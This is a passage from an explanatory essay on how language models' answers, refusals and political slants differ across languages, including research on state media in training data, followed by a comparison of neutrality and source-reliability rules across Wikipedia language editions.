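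People can see and correct their account settings. But a country setting may only record where someone pays her bills, and a family may share one account. More detailed settings would be more accurate but also more dangerous. A chatbot that stored its users' religions could give better advice about fasting, but in a country that punishes people for leaving Islam, that record could put a convert in prison. Developers shouldn't collect such information unless they need it.

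What people say about themselves in a conversation is usually better evidence of their community than the language they write in, and they can choose what to reveal. Deciding what to infer from it is still difficult. Someone who says she is Mexican while asking for a mole recipe wants the model to know which ingredients she can buy, but she has not asked it to assume that she shares most Mexicans' views on abortion.

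Those views vary widely within a country. Evans and colleagues report that 70% of Mexican adults without a secondary education think using marijuana is morally wrong, compared with 39% of those with one. In Spain, women are 22 percentage points more likely than men to object to pornography. In Argentina, 53% of adults call abortion morally unacceptable, so a model that treated this as the Argentine norm would be wrong about nearly half the country. Knowing a user's nationality for certain wouldn't fix this. More personal information might help. Cai and Zafarani found that a model predicted people's judgments of hate speech better from their earlier ratings than from their backgrounds. But a model that adapted to users' past opinions could tell them only what they already believed.

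Asking is the most accurate method when the question is about what users need rather than who they are. For example, "Where is the wedding?" is easy to answer and reveals little, while "What is your religion?" is intrusive and wouldn't show whether a user wants a religious answer. The main drawback of asking is that it is annoying, so a model should probably ask only when the reply would change its answer in an important way. Often it can instead answer first and add a sentence about what would be different elsewhere.

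For most questions about values, a developer doesn't need to identify the user's community, because the model can describe the main views to everyone. A person who wants the Catholic position on divorce can ask for it, and the model won't give it to others just because of their accent or nationality.

### Switching languages to get different norms

Some people may like being able to change a model's norms by switching languages. A Moroccan who reads Spanish could ask about Ceuta in both languages to see how Morocco and Spain each present their case. A bilingual teenager whose chatbot is prudish about contraception in one language could get a frank answer in the other. Many bilingual people also use their languages for different parts of their lives, and someone who writes to a chatbot in her grandmother's language may want an answer that reflects her family's culture.

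But unlike a newspaper, a chatbot doesn't show whose view its answer reflects. Unless it says that its answers depend on language, a user has no reason to try a second language, and only people who speak one well enough can do so. In Barmettler's study, Gemini refused 98% of the German questions that came with only a summary, but 54% of the Romansh ones. A Swiss voter could therefore improve her chances of an answer by asking in Romansh, which only about 60,000 people speak regularly.

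Defending the switch as a freedom has a more general problem, which is that it is hard to see why a person's access to an answer should depend on which languages she learned. If a restriction in one language protects people from serious harm, anyone who speaks a second language can get around it. And people who speak only the first language shouldn't have to live with a restriction that doesn't protect anyone.

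The freedom that matters here is choosing a perspective, and a developer can offer that directly. A user could write in Arabic, "Explain Ceuta the way a Spanish newspaper would", and get the Spanish case without knowing any Spanish. A user can also ask for her grandmother's way of speaking without getting her grandmother's political views.

But if a developer carelessly removed the differences between languages, some users could lose access to fuller answers. Someone who gets a censored or incomplete answer in her own language may be able to get a fuller one only by switching to English. Consistent answers would help her only if the fuller one became available in both languages.

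## How models' answers already change with language, and why

Because the Oversight Board asked all its questions in English, its study couldn't show whether speakers of other languages get more refusals. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues tested this in *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*. They collected 1,118 provocative questions and statements about politics, religion, sexuality, hated groups and generally dangerous subjects, and translated them from English into 13 languages. Native speakers checked the translations. The researchers gathered more than 700,000 replies from 15 models, all now outdated, and queried the online ones through internet connections in up to 12 countries.

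They counted both open refusals and what they call soft moderation, in which a model responds but evades the question, leaves something out, misleads the user or buries the answer in warnings. Three of the languages show the range. (Some of these figures come from subtracting one published rate from another.)

| Language | Open refusals | Evasive or partial replies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 8.9% | 24.9% | 33.8% |
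| German | 13.3% | 14.3% | 27.6% |
| Portuguese | 6.6% | 15.8% | 22.4% |

German had the most open refusals of the 13 languages. Zulu had the most evasive replies and the highest total, and Portuguese had the lowest total. The German figure is somewhat uncertain, because an appendix to the paper describes German as having the lowest refusal rate.

A fair comparison requires the same questions in every language. For each country and subject, Lipphardt and colleagues picked ten items that every model received and drew up to ten more at random. They write that they put each item to the models in every language, but they don't say whether they made a new random draw for each language. If they did, up to half of the items could have differed between languages. That seems unlikely to explain much of the 11-point gap between Zulu and Portuguese, because the draws would have come from the same pools.

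A bigger problem is how broadly the study defines moderation. When given the statement "Gay people are a burden to our society," Gemini strongly disagreed and explained why. The researchers counted this as soft moderation because the user didn't seem to want a debate. By this measure, a model that argued with bigots in Zulu and agreed with them in Portuguese would look more open in Portuguese. Many other items, such as a request for help bullying someone into suicide, deserve a refusal in any language. The models moderated about 53% of the hateful items but only 17% of the political ones, and each language's total combines all subjects. So the Zulu figure doesn't mean that Zulu speakers lose a third of the information they ask for.

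The measured amount of soft moderation also depends heavily on which model classifies the replies. The researchers' own classifier flagged 54% of them, while two general-purpose models flagged about 16% and 17%. Comparisons between languages may be more reliable than the totals, but only if the classifiers work equally well on Zulu and German replies.

The choice of model mattered more than the choice of language. Claude 3.5 Haiku moderated 38% of its replies, and GPT-4.1 moderated 21%. On statements about religion in China, the online version of DeepSeek moderated 41% and GPT-4o mini under 2%.

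Location seemed to matter too. Connections from Russia had the highest moderation rate, 33.0% compared with an average of 29.8%, but this result is hard to interpret because only three of the eight online models worked from Russia, and one of them was Claude 3.5 Haiku, which moderated the most. Comparing locations within one model avoids this problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated over half of the items about German politics when the connection came from India, about 35% when it came from Germany and about 29% when it came from Brazil. It's hard to think of a community norm that would explain these differences.

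### Political positions and tone

Models also take different sides in different languages. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* includes seven questions about disputes between sides that speak different languages. In 36.7% of cases (18 of 49), a model reversed its position when the researchers switched from one side's language to the other's. GPT-4o-mini, for example, supported Greece's claims in the Aegean in Greek and Türkiye's in Turkish.

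Some of these reversals could be chance. The researchers used settings that encourage varied answers and took the majority of three answers, and every model changed sides at least once when they merely reworded a question. But the models also tended to favor the side whose language the question was in, which chance wouldn't explain.

Most other studies use the Political Compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements that places people on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. In *Bias Beyond Borders*, Nadeem, Seth and colleagues (2026) gave models human translations of the statements in 33 languages and found that answers to the same statements differed by language. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) ranked five models, including GPT-5.2, in English, Spanish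 and French. The order reversed between English and another language in four or five of the ten pairs of models. An auditor who found one model to the left of another in English might therefore find the opposite in French.

Some of those reversals were between models with nearly the same score. The general pattern held when the researchers used new translations, but the size of a particular shift, and sometimes its direction, depended on the wording and the questionnaire.

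In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in 14 languages, with 300 combinations of language, wording, answer format and other details for each model. Language affected the scores, but so did the phrasing of the instructions and the answer format. They conclude that a model's position drifts between languages, but that the drift doesn't reflect distinct cultural reasoning. This is compatible with the reversed rankings, since a small drift is enough to swap two models with close scores.

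Differences are also smaller in some settings. Levy Yeyati and colleagues describe a study of voting-advice questions in five Western European languages that found almost no significant differences. In the Swiss vote study, only two of eight models differed significantly between languages. This may be partly because all but one of the languages in these two studies have plenty of text online.

Tone also varies with language, and this variation is easier to defend. *Why AI behaves differently in different languages* (Tran, 2026) describes a study in which Claude used more polite phrasing and showed more warmth in Arabic. *Ai, quanto incide la lingua sulle risposte di Claude?* (Sky TG24, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also developed a system to analyze the values Claude expresses in conversations with users and how they change with the language. Real conversations show what users experience,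 but they are weak evidence that language itself causes a difference, because people who write to Claude in Arabic may be more polite than those who write in English, or may want different things.

### Three possible causes

At least three things a model might pick up in training could make its answers differ by language. Each predicts a different pattern.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
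| Local opinion: the model learned what people who write in the language think | Differences between languages match differences between their speakers, on moral as well as political questions |
| Controlled media: the model learned text that a government wrote or shaped | Answers in a country's language favor its government, mainly on political subjects and where the press isn't free |
| Too little training: the model saw too little text in the language | More mistakes, evasions and erratic answers in languages with little text, on every subject and with no consistent political direction |

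The existing differences would be a form of community norm only if they came from local opinion. More than one explanation can be true, and they can reinforce each other. For example, if a language has little text online, a government can supply a large share of it.

### Do the answers match what local people think?

If models have learned local opinion, their answers in each language should resemble those of its speakers. *Multilingual Large Language Models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) tested this by comparing one model's civic and moral judgments in several languages with the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. These surveys ask people in many countries whether acts such as divorce or cheating on taxes can be justified. The model's judgments varied meaningfully by language, but the variation didn't preserve the cultural diversity found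 in the surveys.

*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) tested whether the moral values of native speakers predicted a model's decisions in their language, and found only sparse and inconsistent links. Models also showed similar patterns in some languages whose speakers have very different cultures. Similarly, in the Swiss results, the gaps between the models' French and German answers didn't follow the gaps between French- and German-speaking voters.

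These studies are evidence against the idea that a model represents the views of the community whose language it is using. The model may still have learned from local people, because models learn from what people write, and people who write a lot online may have different opinions from those who answer surveys. A model could have learned the views of Arabic-speaking bloggers accurately and still be wrong about most Arabs. But learning bloggers' views accurately would do little to support the case for community norms, because few people want the most frequent posters to set their community's norms.

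A language may also carry traces of the institutions its speakers live under. People who deal with corrupt courts may write about promises or bribes differently than people who trust theirs. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* tests this with six leading models in nine languages chosen to cover a wide range of institutional quality. It finds that such traces may shape the models' moral reasoning, particularly when a dilemma leaves the role of institutions unclear, and that they can be suppressed. Even if this is right, people who live under bad institutions don't necessarily approve of them. If a model learned from Nigerian writing that officials often expect bribes, it shouldn't infer that Nigerians think bribery is fine.

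### Too little training

Zulu seems a good candidate for this explanation. Lipphardt and colleagues suggest that a model trained on little Zulu text may respond cautiously because it hasn't learned what Zulu speakers would find offensive. They also suggest that the way models split words into fragments could be a cause. Zulu builds long words out of many parts, so a harmless word could produce a fragment that looks like part of a banned one. The researchers acknowledge that both suggestions are speculation, and they also mention deliberate bias as a possibility.

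Older results on moral reasoning are similar. *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?* (Khandelwal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) evaluated GPT-4 and two other models on a psychological test in which a person judges a dilemma and picks the considerations that matter most. Higher scores mean more appeal to general principles and less to self-interest or existing rules. The models scored substantially lower in Hindi and Swahili than in English, Spanish, Russian or Chinese. Lack of training text is a more likely cause than culture, because speakers of the other four languages also differ a great deal, yet the scores showed no clear trend among those languages. Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers, but the relevant figure is its share of the training text.

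A lack of training can also make a model look politically moderate. Debevc and colleagues point out that random answers on the Political Compass average out to the exact center, so a small model that barely understands the statements can score as a centrist.

Limited training data doesn't explain every difference. Chinese has an enormous amount of text online, but models still answer questions about China's government differently in Chinese. Limited data also can't easily explain why answers would consistently favor one government over another.

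### Tracing state media into a model

Waight and colleagues, whose experiment with news articles scripted by the Chinese state came up earlier, make the most detailed case that controlled media is a cause of these differences. They draw on six connected studies and acknowledge that each study's results, taken alone, could have other explanations.

Waight and colleagues began by looking for state-coordinated text in training data. They collected 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of Xi Jinping. They then searched nearly 190 million Chinese pages in CulturaX, a public collection of training text, for long runs of wording shared with those articles. About 3.1 million pages (1.64%) matched, which is about 41 times the number of pages that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among pages that mentioned political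 leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3% to 24%.

Only 12% of the matching pages came from a known government or news site. The text had spread elsewhere on the web, so a developer who excluded official websites would still collect most of it.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the researchers tested whether the companies' models had memorized the same kind of text. They gave the models the first ten words of 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, a rate at least as high as for phrases typical of other Chinese web pages. A model that can finish a phrase was very probably trained on it, but this doesn't show that the phrase changed the model's answers.

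The training experiment is the only one of the six studies in which the researchers changed what a model learned. They trained copies of Llama 2, a small open model, on three kinds of Chinese text:

- news articles that the government had scripted
- other state-controlled news from the same period on the same topics
- a random selection of Chinese web pages

All three made the model more favorable to China's government when asked in Chinese, but the scripted articles had the strongest effect. Comparing them separates the effect of propaganda from the effect of learning more Chinese. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model denied that China was an autocracy and called it a democratic country, whereas it still called China autocratic after training on the same number of ordinary web pages.

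The scripted articles also affected answers in other languages. The effect was largest in languages that share characters with mainland China's simplified script, such as traditional Chinese and Japanese. So state media in one language can influence a model's answers in another, including answers to people in Taiwan and Japan.

This is causal evidence that state-scripted text can make a model more favorable to a government, but it doesn't show how large the effect is in ChatGPT. The experiment used Llama 2, which had been trained on very little Chinese, and added the scripted articles near the end of training, when new text tends to have more influence. Waight and colleagues repeated the experiment with the newer Llama 3.1, but they can't know how closely the training in either experiment resembles that of commercial models.

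### Asking about China in two languages

To look for the same effect in commercial models, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system in both Chinese and English. They translated each pair of answers into the same language so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing which language each was first written in. For questions about China, the assistants picked the answer to the Chinese-language question as more favorable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, they picked it 52.8% of the time, about what guessing would produce.

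Other models showed the same pattern when a language model judged the answers. The answer to the Chinese question was more favorable in 69% of comparisons for Claude 3 Sonnet and 88% for the larger Claude 3 Opus, and in 73% for GPT-3.5 and 84% for GPT-4o. If too little training in Chinese caused this pattern, it should be weaker in larger models, which are generally better at Chinese, but it was stronger.

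Several models were also more favorable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but not to Britain or the United States. This rules out a general tendency to be nicer in Chinese. The pattern fits well with the influence of state-controlled media, since Chinese state outlets usually treat Russia and North Korea gently.

The researchers changed only the language of the question in these comparisons, so the results show that the language caused the difference, but not why. Many Chinese people are proud of their country and say so online, so a model might also praise China more in Chinese because it learned from their posts. The training experiment makes state media a more plausible cause, but it doesn't rule out the influence of local opinion.

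*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that Western models avoided topics banned in China when asked in simplified Chinese, but not when asked in the traditional characters common in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The language is largely the same, so a lack of training in Chinese can't explain the difference very well. Controlled media can explain it, but so can local opinion, since people in Taipei and Beijing disagree about many of these topics.

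The effect also appears in questions that real people asked. Waight and colleagues took 822 questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party from a public record of ChatGPT conversations, and another 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. Again the models were more favorable in Chinese. In a sample of political requests from the ChatGPT conversations, half were for text to use in school essays or work tasks, so some of this favorable language has probably reached other readers.

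### Press freedom in 37 countries

If controlled media causes the effect, the effect should appear in other countries with an unfree press and be mostly absent in countries with a free one. Waight and colleagues tested this in 37 countries whose official languages are spoken mainly within their borders. They asked four models about each country's leaders and institutions in English and in the local language, then compared the results with the country's score on the World Press Freedom Index.

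The local-language answers tended to favor the government more in countries with less press freedom. In the countries with the freest press, they were about as favorable as the English answers or somewhat less so.

This result is a correlation, and countries with an unfree press differ from others in many ways, such as being poorer on the whole or perhaps having languages with less text online. The researchers therefore asked about the United States and China in the same 37 languages. They found no link with press freedom, so models aren't simply more positive in the languages of unfree countries. The results were nearly the same when the researchers used Spanish or Chinese instead of English as the comparison language.

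Those checks make too little training an unlikely explanation, but they can't separate the effect of state newspapers from the effects of other features of an unfree press. If people in Turkmenistan avoid criticizing their president online because they are afraid, the available text will be too favorable to him even if it includes no scripted articles. Weak institutions could also affect what people write in the language. The distinction matters little for this debate because praise that comes from fear or propaganda, like silence about the Saudi king, isn't a community norm.

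The choice of countries also limits the result, because it leaves out widely shared languages such as Spanish and Arabic. A government that controls only a small part of the text in a language probably has less influence on a model's answers in that language. An Arabic answer about Egypt, for instance, also draws on text from Morocco, Lebanon and Qatar.

### Do newer models still do this?

The original tests used models from 2023 and 2024, so the researchers repeated some of the tests with the newest models available when the paper came out in May 2026. *Cross-National Audit*, a page on the project's website, covers models including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The models still give more favorable answers about countries with less press freedom in those countries' own languages than in English.

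The researchers changed their method, so exact comparisons with the older results are unwise. In the paper, a single model judged each pair of answers. In the new test, a panel of six models judged most pairs, but only one model judged the answers from DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. Four of the six panel models were also being tested. Averaging the six judgments should limit the effect of a model favoring its own answers, but it wouldn't remove a bias that all six share.

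The new test also drops any question that the model refused in either language, whereas the paper included refusals in its comparisons. This makes little difference for GPT-5.5, which refused 2.5% of the questions, but DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6%. It probably refused the most sensitive questions, so the remaining two-thirds may give a poor idea of how it handles criticism of governments.

Models may differ in how favorable they are to each government, but the differences between languages persisted through two years of improvement in capability. This would be expected if the training text causes them, because a better model learns more from its text, including the propaganda.

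### What developers and governments add directly

Governments can affect models through regulation as well as through training text. China regulates its AI companies, and *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* distinguishes the resulting restrictions from biases that models pick up from society. Waight and colleagues found that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 gave a more favorable answer about China than GPT-4o on 99% of their questions, in both Chinese and English. OpenAI's models have also learned from Chinese text on the web, so that text alone probably doesn't explain such a large gap in English.

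Noels and colleagues looked for this kind of restriction by asking 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia about 2,371 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. They counted refusals and omissions, where an omission is a fact that most models mention but one leaves out. They found some restriction in models from every region, and it mostly seemed tailored to the audience in the developer's own country. But their count of omissions misses anything that most of the models leave out.

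A developer's influence on a model's answers is often hard to separate from the language's. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that a company's home region affects its training data, the languages it supports and its moderation policies. Comparing a Chinese model in Chinese with an American model in English mixes these effects with the effect of language. Comparing one model's answers in two languages keeps the company the same, although it may have put more work into one language than the other. Levy Yeyati and colleagues argue that companies have a reason to put more work into English, since regulators and researchers mostly examine models in English and users rarely see what speakers of other languages get.

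### Hiding the difference without fixing it

Developers can reduce these differences without removing their cause. Many models now reason in writing before answering, and the language of that reasoning may matter more than the language of the question. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) gave 13 models moral dilemmas in English and Chinese and varied the reasoning language separately, for example by having a model reason in Chinese about an English dilemma. The language of reasoning accounted for twice as much of the variation in judgments as the language of the dilemma.

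A developer could therefore make its model more consistent by having it always reason in English, but users in every language would then get judgments shaped by English text. Nadeem and colleagues' method raises the same issue because it uses English as the reference when adjusting a model's internal calculations to make political ideas look alike in every language. They report that this reduces political bias with little loss of quality, but an Urdu speaker might reasonably ask why English was the standard.

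Waight and colleagues warn that hidden translation or extensive further training could remove the gap between languages without removing the influence of state media. Researchers would then lose their main way of detecting that influence, because they found the slant in Chinese answers by comparing them with English ones.

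## How Wikipedia's language editions differ on neutrality and sources

Wikipedia's language editions also give different answers to the same question. But their rules and most of the arguments behind them are public, so it is easier to find out whether a difference is deliberate than it is with a language model.

The most important rule is the neutral point of view, or NPOV. English Wikipedia's version requires articles to represent "fairly, proportionately, and, as far as possible, without editorial bias" every significant view that reliable sources have published. Johnson, Liou and colleagues (2025), in *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia*, explain that this produces a neutral summary of views that may not themselves be neutral. (Most of them work for the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia but leaves the articles to volunteers.) For example, if nearly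 every reliable source about a dictator is damning, a neutral article about him will be damning too.

Under Wikipedia's neutral point of view (NPOV) policy, editors shouldn't state opinions as facts or facts as opinions. "Scientists believe that the Earth is round," for example, presents a fact as an opinion. Editors should also give each view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources, which Wikipedia calls due weight. An article about the Earth therefore doesn't give equal space to the belief that it is flat, though that belief can have its own article.

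Editions can differ in tone even when their facts agree. In March 2010, the German article on Osama bin Laden called him a terrorist, the English one called him the leader of a terrorist organization, and the Arabic one called him the founder and leader of al-Qaeda. English editors also disagreed among themselves, and one complained on the article's discussion page that they might as well write "freedom-fighting organization".

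Due weight can lead to different articles even when both editions follow it. Ethiopia has built a huge dam on the Blue Nile, the river that supplies more than half of the water reaching Egypt. Suppose that eight of every ten reliable sources in Amharic are mainly about the dam's electricity and two are about its effects downstream, while the proportions are reversed in Arabic. If editors give each subject space in proportion to its coverage in these sources, four-fifths of the Amharic article will be about electricity, compared with one-fifth of the Arabic article. Readers of the two articles would probably form different opinions of the dam, even if every sentence in both were true.

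Wikipedia's neutral point of view (NPOV) policy doesn't limit editors to sources in their own language. If editors could read and use the sources in both languages, two editions' articles on the same subject would be much more alike. But volunteers mostly use what they can read and get hold of, and English Wikipedia's policy is to prefer English sources when those in other languages are no better. Much of the difference between editions therefore comes from what editors can read, not from disagreement about neutrality. Editions with few sources in their own language may instead end up presenting outsiders' views, as Johnson and Lescak (2022) point out in *Considerations for Multilingual Wikipedia Research*.

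Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia, objects that the policy makes neutrality depend on an earlier decision about which sources are reliable. People with different worldviews disagree about that, so he thinks ruling out sources in advance makes the whole encyclopedia biased. He is right that the choice of sources comes first and isn't neutral between worldviews. But an encyclopedia that made no such choice would have to repeat everything, and some reasons for rejecting a source, such as invented interviews, should persuade people of any politics. Wikipedia also distinguishes bias from unreliability. A government press release may be very biased and still be good evidence of the government's position.

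### Which rules the editions share

Neutrality is a principle across Wikipedia, but many editions appear to have no written policy on it. Johnson and colleagues counted a neutral point of view (NPOV) page in 126 of the more than 300 editions in 2025. They looked for titles equivalent to that of the English policy, so they could have missed rules with different names. The count also doesn't show whether pages with the same title set the same rules.

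An edition without its own neutrality page may still treat neutrality as a norm. In *A global standard for Neutral Point of View*, published in the Signpost, a newspaper produced by Wikipedia's volunteers, Risker writes that younger editions often had only a link to another edition's policy, usually the English one. But the English policy has become long and complicated, so the link is little help to an editor who doesn't read English well.

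Some differences between the editions' written rules look deliberate. People in mainland China, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore all write Chinese Wikipedia, and under its rules they should not write as if every reader lived in the same place, for example by calling China "our country". An edition whose editors nearly all live in one country has less need for this rule.

Korean Wikipedia may be stricter than English Wikipedia about praise. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (Song, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) reports one editor's view that Korean neutrality rules out praise that English Wikipedia allows if it has a source. A sentence such as "Critics called her the finest cellist of her generation" might then be acceptable in English with a good citation but not in Korean. Other Korean editors may interpret the rule differently. If this editor is right, the two communities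 disagree about what a neutral tone is, and more sources wouldn't settle the disagreement.

Even the largest editions have grown apart in their rules, and a shortage of editors is less likely to be the reason there. In *Rules and Rule-Making in the Five Largest Wikipedias*, Hwang and Shaw (2022) traced 780 rule pages in English, French, German, Japanese and Spanish from each edition's early days to the end of 2020. English had 313, and each of the others had between 105 and 127. They identified shared rules by the links that connect a page in one language to its counterpart in another. The overlap between the five sets of rules shrank over time, although editors did most of their work on the shared rules.

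Linked pages have the same subject but may give different instructions. Two NPOV pages would count as shared even if one allowed sourced praise and the other didn't. The method could also exaggerate differences. If the English edition covered in three pages what the German edition covered in one, two of the English pages might appear unique.

Editors wrote roughly 50% to 80% of each edition's rules in its first five years, according to the Community Data Science Collective's *Replication data release for examining how rules and rule-making across Wikipedias evolve*, which summarizes the same research. Sometimes very few people made these rules official. *Templates and sovereignty* (Jankowski, Celis Bueno and colleagues, 2026) followed 15 rules in the English, Spanish, Arabic, Dutch and French editions, tracking who added or changed the label at the top of each page that marks it as a proposal,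 a guideline or an official policy. For ten of the 15 rules, just 32 people made all of these changes, with hardly any argument.

English and Spanish editors argued more and settled their disputes differently. Spanish editors voted on the status of their rule on reliable sources, with 38 people taking part. English editors debated the status of their own rule at length and surveyed 40 people without reaching a decision. The dispute ended shortly after Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's other co-founder, changed the rule's label himself. Dutch editors never labeled their "Balance" rule, so a count of official policies would miss it.

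The study makes it harder to use Wikipedia's rules as evidence of what a whole language community wants. The 38 people who voted on the Spanish rule were entitled to decide how to run their encyclopedia, but a chatbot's developer couldn't reasonably treat their vote as the will of Spanish speakers. The evidence is limited, though, because none of these 15 rules is the neutrality policy itself, and editors who saw a new label and left it alone may well have agreed with it.

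### Lists of trusted and distrusted sources

Some editions keep a perennial sources list, which records what editors have decided about sources they often argue over. The English list classifies some sources as generally reliable, some as generally unreliable, and some as having no consensus. Editors should almost never cite a deprecated source, and the software blocks links to a blacklisted one. Johnson and colleagues stress that the list summarizes past discussions and isn't a set of inflexible rulings. They also cite a finding that suggests these judgments have an effect. Once editors decide a source is unreliable, the median time it stays in an article falls to about a third of what it was.

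*A Comparative Study of Reference Reliability in Multiple Language Editions of Wikipedia* (Baigutanova, Saez-Trumper and colleagues, 2023) compared the lists as they stood in May 2023. Twelve editions had a list, but editors were actively maintaining only six. The study compared four of those six, leaving out the Persian list, which had only 14 sources, and the French list, which had no explicit verdicts.

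| Edition | Web domains on its list, May 2023 | Of these, also on the English list | Articles citing a source on the edition's own list | Articles citing a source on the English list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,156 | all | 22.9% | 22.9% |
| Chinese | 211 | 37 (17.5%) | 10.0% | 11.5% |
| Russian | 60 | 9 (15.0%) | 5.7% | 11.6% |
| Swedish | 51 | 28 (54.9%) | 0.8% | 2.4% |

Editors list the sources they argue about, and Russian editors have to judge Russian newspapers that few English editors have ever opened. The low overlaps therefore don't mean that Russian and Chinese editors disagree with English ones. A high overlap wouldn't prove agreement either, because two lists can include the same newspaper and rate it differently.

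Although the Russian list has only 60 domains, they appeared in about half as many Russian articles as the 1,156 domains on the English list did. The Swedish edition's very low percentages are probably due mainly to a bot that wrote a large share of its articles from databases, since automatic articles about subjects such as beetles or lakes rarely cite newspapers.

Baigutanova and colleagues applied English Wikipedia's ratings of sources to more than five million articles in 314 editions. Russian, Armenian, Chinese, French and Bulgarian articles cited sources that English editors had deprecated or blacklisted unusually often. The results show where other editions depart from English editors' judgments, but those judgments aren't necessarily right.

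The Russian and Armenian results came mainly from lenta.ru, a Russian online newspaper that English Wikipedia had blacklisted. Its editors object mainly to what lenta.ru has published since March 2014, when the newspaper's owner replaced the chief editor and many of the journalists quit. They generally accept its earlier reporting. A count of web domains doesn't separate the two periods, so a Russian article citing a lenta.ru report on a 2009 hockey final would look badly sourced. The count also doesn't show when editors added a citation, and some citations may date from before anyone objected to the source.

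On Chinese Wikipedia, most of the excess came from two sources with opposite politics. Huanqiu.com belongs to a daily tabloid that the Chinese Communist Party controls. The Epoch Times has links to Falun Gong, a religious movement that the party has banned. Editors with different politics probably each cited the sources they read. If they had all followed the party's view of which sources to trust, they would hardly have cited the Epoch Times so often. Some of the citations may also be proper, since a party newspaper is good evidence of the party's position.

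Culture is an even less likely explanation for the French result. The biggest contributor was city-data.com, an American website with statistics about American towns, and French speakers have no obvious attachment to it. Perhaps French editors thought it was good enough for a town's population, or perhaps nobody had got around to replacing it.

The best way to tell whether an edition accepts a source by judgment or neglect is to check whether its editors ever discussed it. In the Russian, Swedish and Chinese editions, many of the most cited sources that English editors had deprecated or blacklisted were missing from the local source list. Editors may have been too busy to discuss them, or may have seen no problem. In the Russian and Chinese editions, some others were listed as having no consensus. Editors had considered those sources and disagreed, so copying the English decision would override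 a local debate.

An edition can have many editors and still have no source list. In 2023, the Nepali and Lithuanian editions had lists, though nobody had updated the verdicts that year. The German, Japanese and Spanish editions, three of the five large ones that Hwang and Shaw studied, had none. Large communities can discuss each source as it comes up, and some may prefer to.

Editors also keep changing their lists of sources. In 2024, editors of the English edition decided that the Anti-Defamation League, an American Jewish civil rights group, was generally unreliable on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Many people took part in a long argument over the decision, so a lack of editors doesn't explain it. It is the kind of decision Sanger has in mind when he says judgments about reliability can bring in a worldview.

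Baigutanova and colleagues suggest that editions could develop their source lists together, with small editions helping to judge their local sources. Editions could probably share evidence more easily than verdicts. If English editors can show that a newspaper invented quotations, editors in every language have a reason to distrust it. But they can reach different conclusions about a state newspaper that is accurate about sports results and misleading about a war.

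### What translation brings with it

A source can also spread from one edition to another without anyone in the second edition judging it. Baigutanova and colleagues checked how often the same articles cited a given source in English and in another language, and found more overlap for deprecated and blacklisted sources than for reliable ones. Filmreference.com, for example, tended to appear in the same articles across languages.

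Translation would explain this, but the measure may give higher scores to sources that English Wikipedia cites less. The measure divides the number of articles that cite a source in both languages by the number that cite it in at least one. English Wikipedia cites the *New York Times* in so many articles that a small edition could cite it in only a fraction of them, even if its editors kept every citation in the articles they translated.

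In the same study, 73% of the Uzbek articles and 58% of the Hebrew articles that cited at least one deprecated or blacklisted source had started as translations, compared with less than 5% in large editions such as Russian, Chinese and German. Many badly sourced articles in Uzbek and Hebrew therefore came from other editions. This doesn't mean that translations are more likely to be badly sourced, because they may make up a similar share of all articles in those two editions.

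Translators carry over another edition's choice of sources unless they replace the citations. According to Johnson and Lescak, many smaller editions make Wikipedia's translation tool widely available, while English Wikipedia restricts it to a select few editors. Translations can therefore be easiest to publish in the editions with the fewest people to check them.

AI makes the same process much faster. A Korean editor built WikiVault, a tool that uses a language model mainly to translate English articles. Song and colleagues found that only 55 people used it in its first ten months, but they used it to produce 11.1% of Korean Wikipedia's new articles and 27% of its added text. The tool also carried over English Wikipedia editors' decisions about what to include and how to present it.

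Korean editors adapted the material that came from English, organized extra reviews when they couldn't keep up, and eventually limited the use of the tool. Without that work, an English norm could replace a Korean one even though nobody had decided it was better. For example, if Korean Wikipedia really is stricter about praise than English Wikipedia, someone has to notice and remove each flattering sentence that comes from English.

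### A common standard for neutrality

In March 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation announced a working group of editors, trustees, researchers and advisers to explore common standards for neutrality policies. In *WMF to explore "common standards" for NPOV policies*, JPxG, Oltrepier and HaeB describe this as the first time the Foundation had tried to lead a review of a core content policy across all languages. At a workshop that month, experienced editors had described the trouble they have when neutrality policies are unclear or underdeveloped. In a letter to volunteers later that year, the Wikimedia Foundation (2025) said it had published an analysis of the existing policies and that the group would propose standards for every edition.

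Some editors objected to the proposed standards before any had been published. One wrote in reply to JPxG and colleagues that each edition's independence protects Wikipedia, because anyone who captured a central authority could influence all the editions at once. This is a good reason not to let the Foundation settle disputes about articles. But an independent edition can also be captured. Nationalist administrators controlled the Croatian Wikipedia for years. It was unclear at first whether the standards would be compulsory. When JPxG asked, a Foundation employee replied only that the group would make recommendations. UTS's *Wikipedia is built on a “neutral point of view”* (2025) says the group's purpose was to standardize the policies of all 342 editions.

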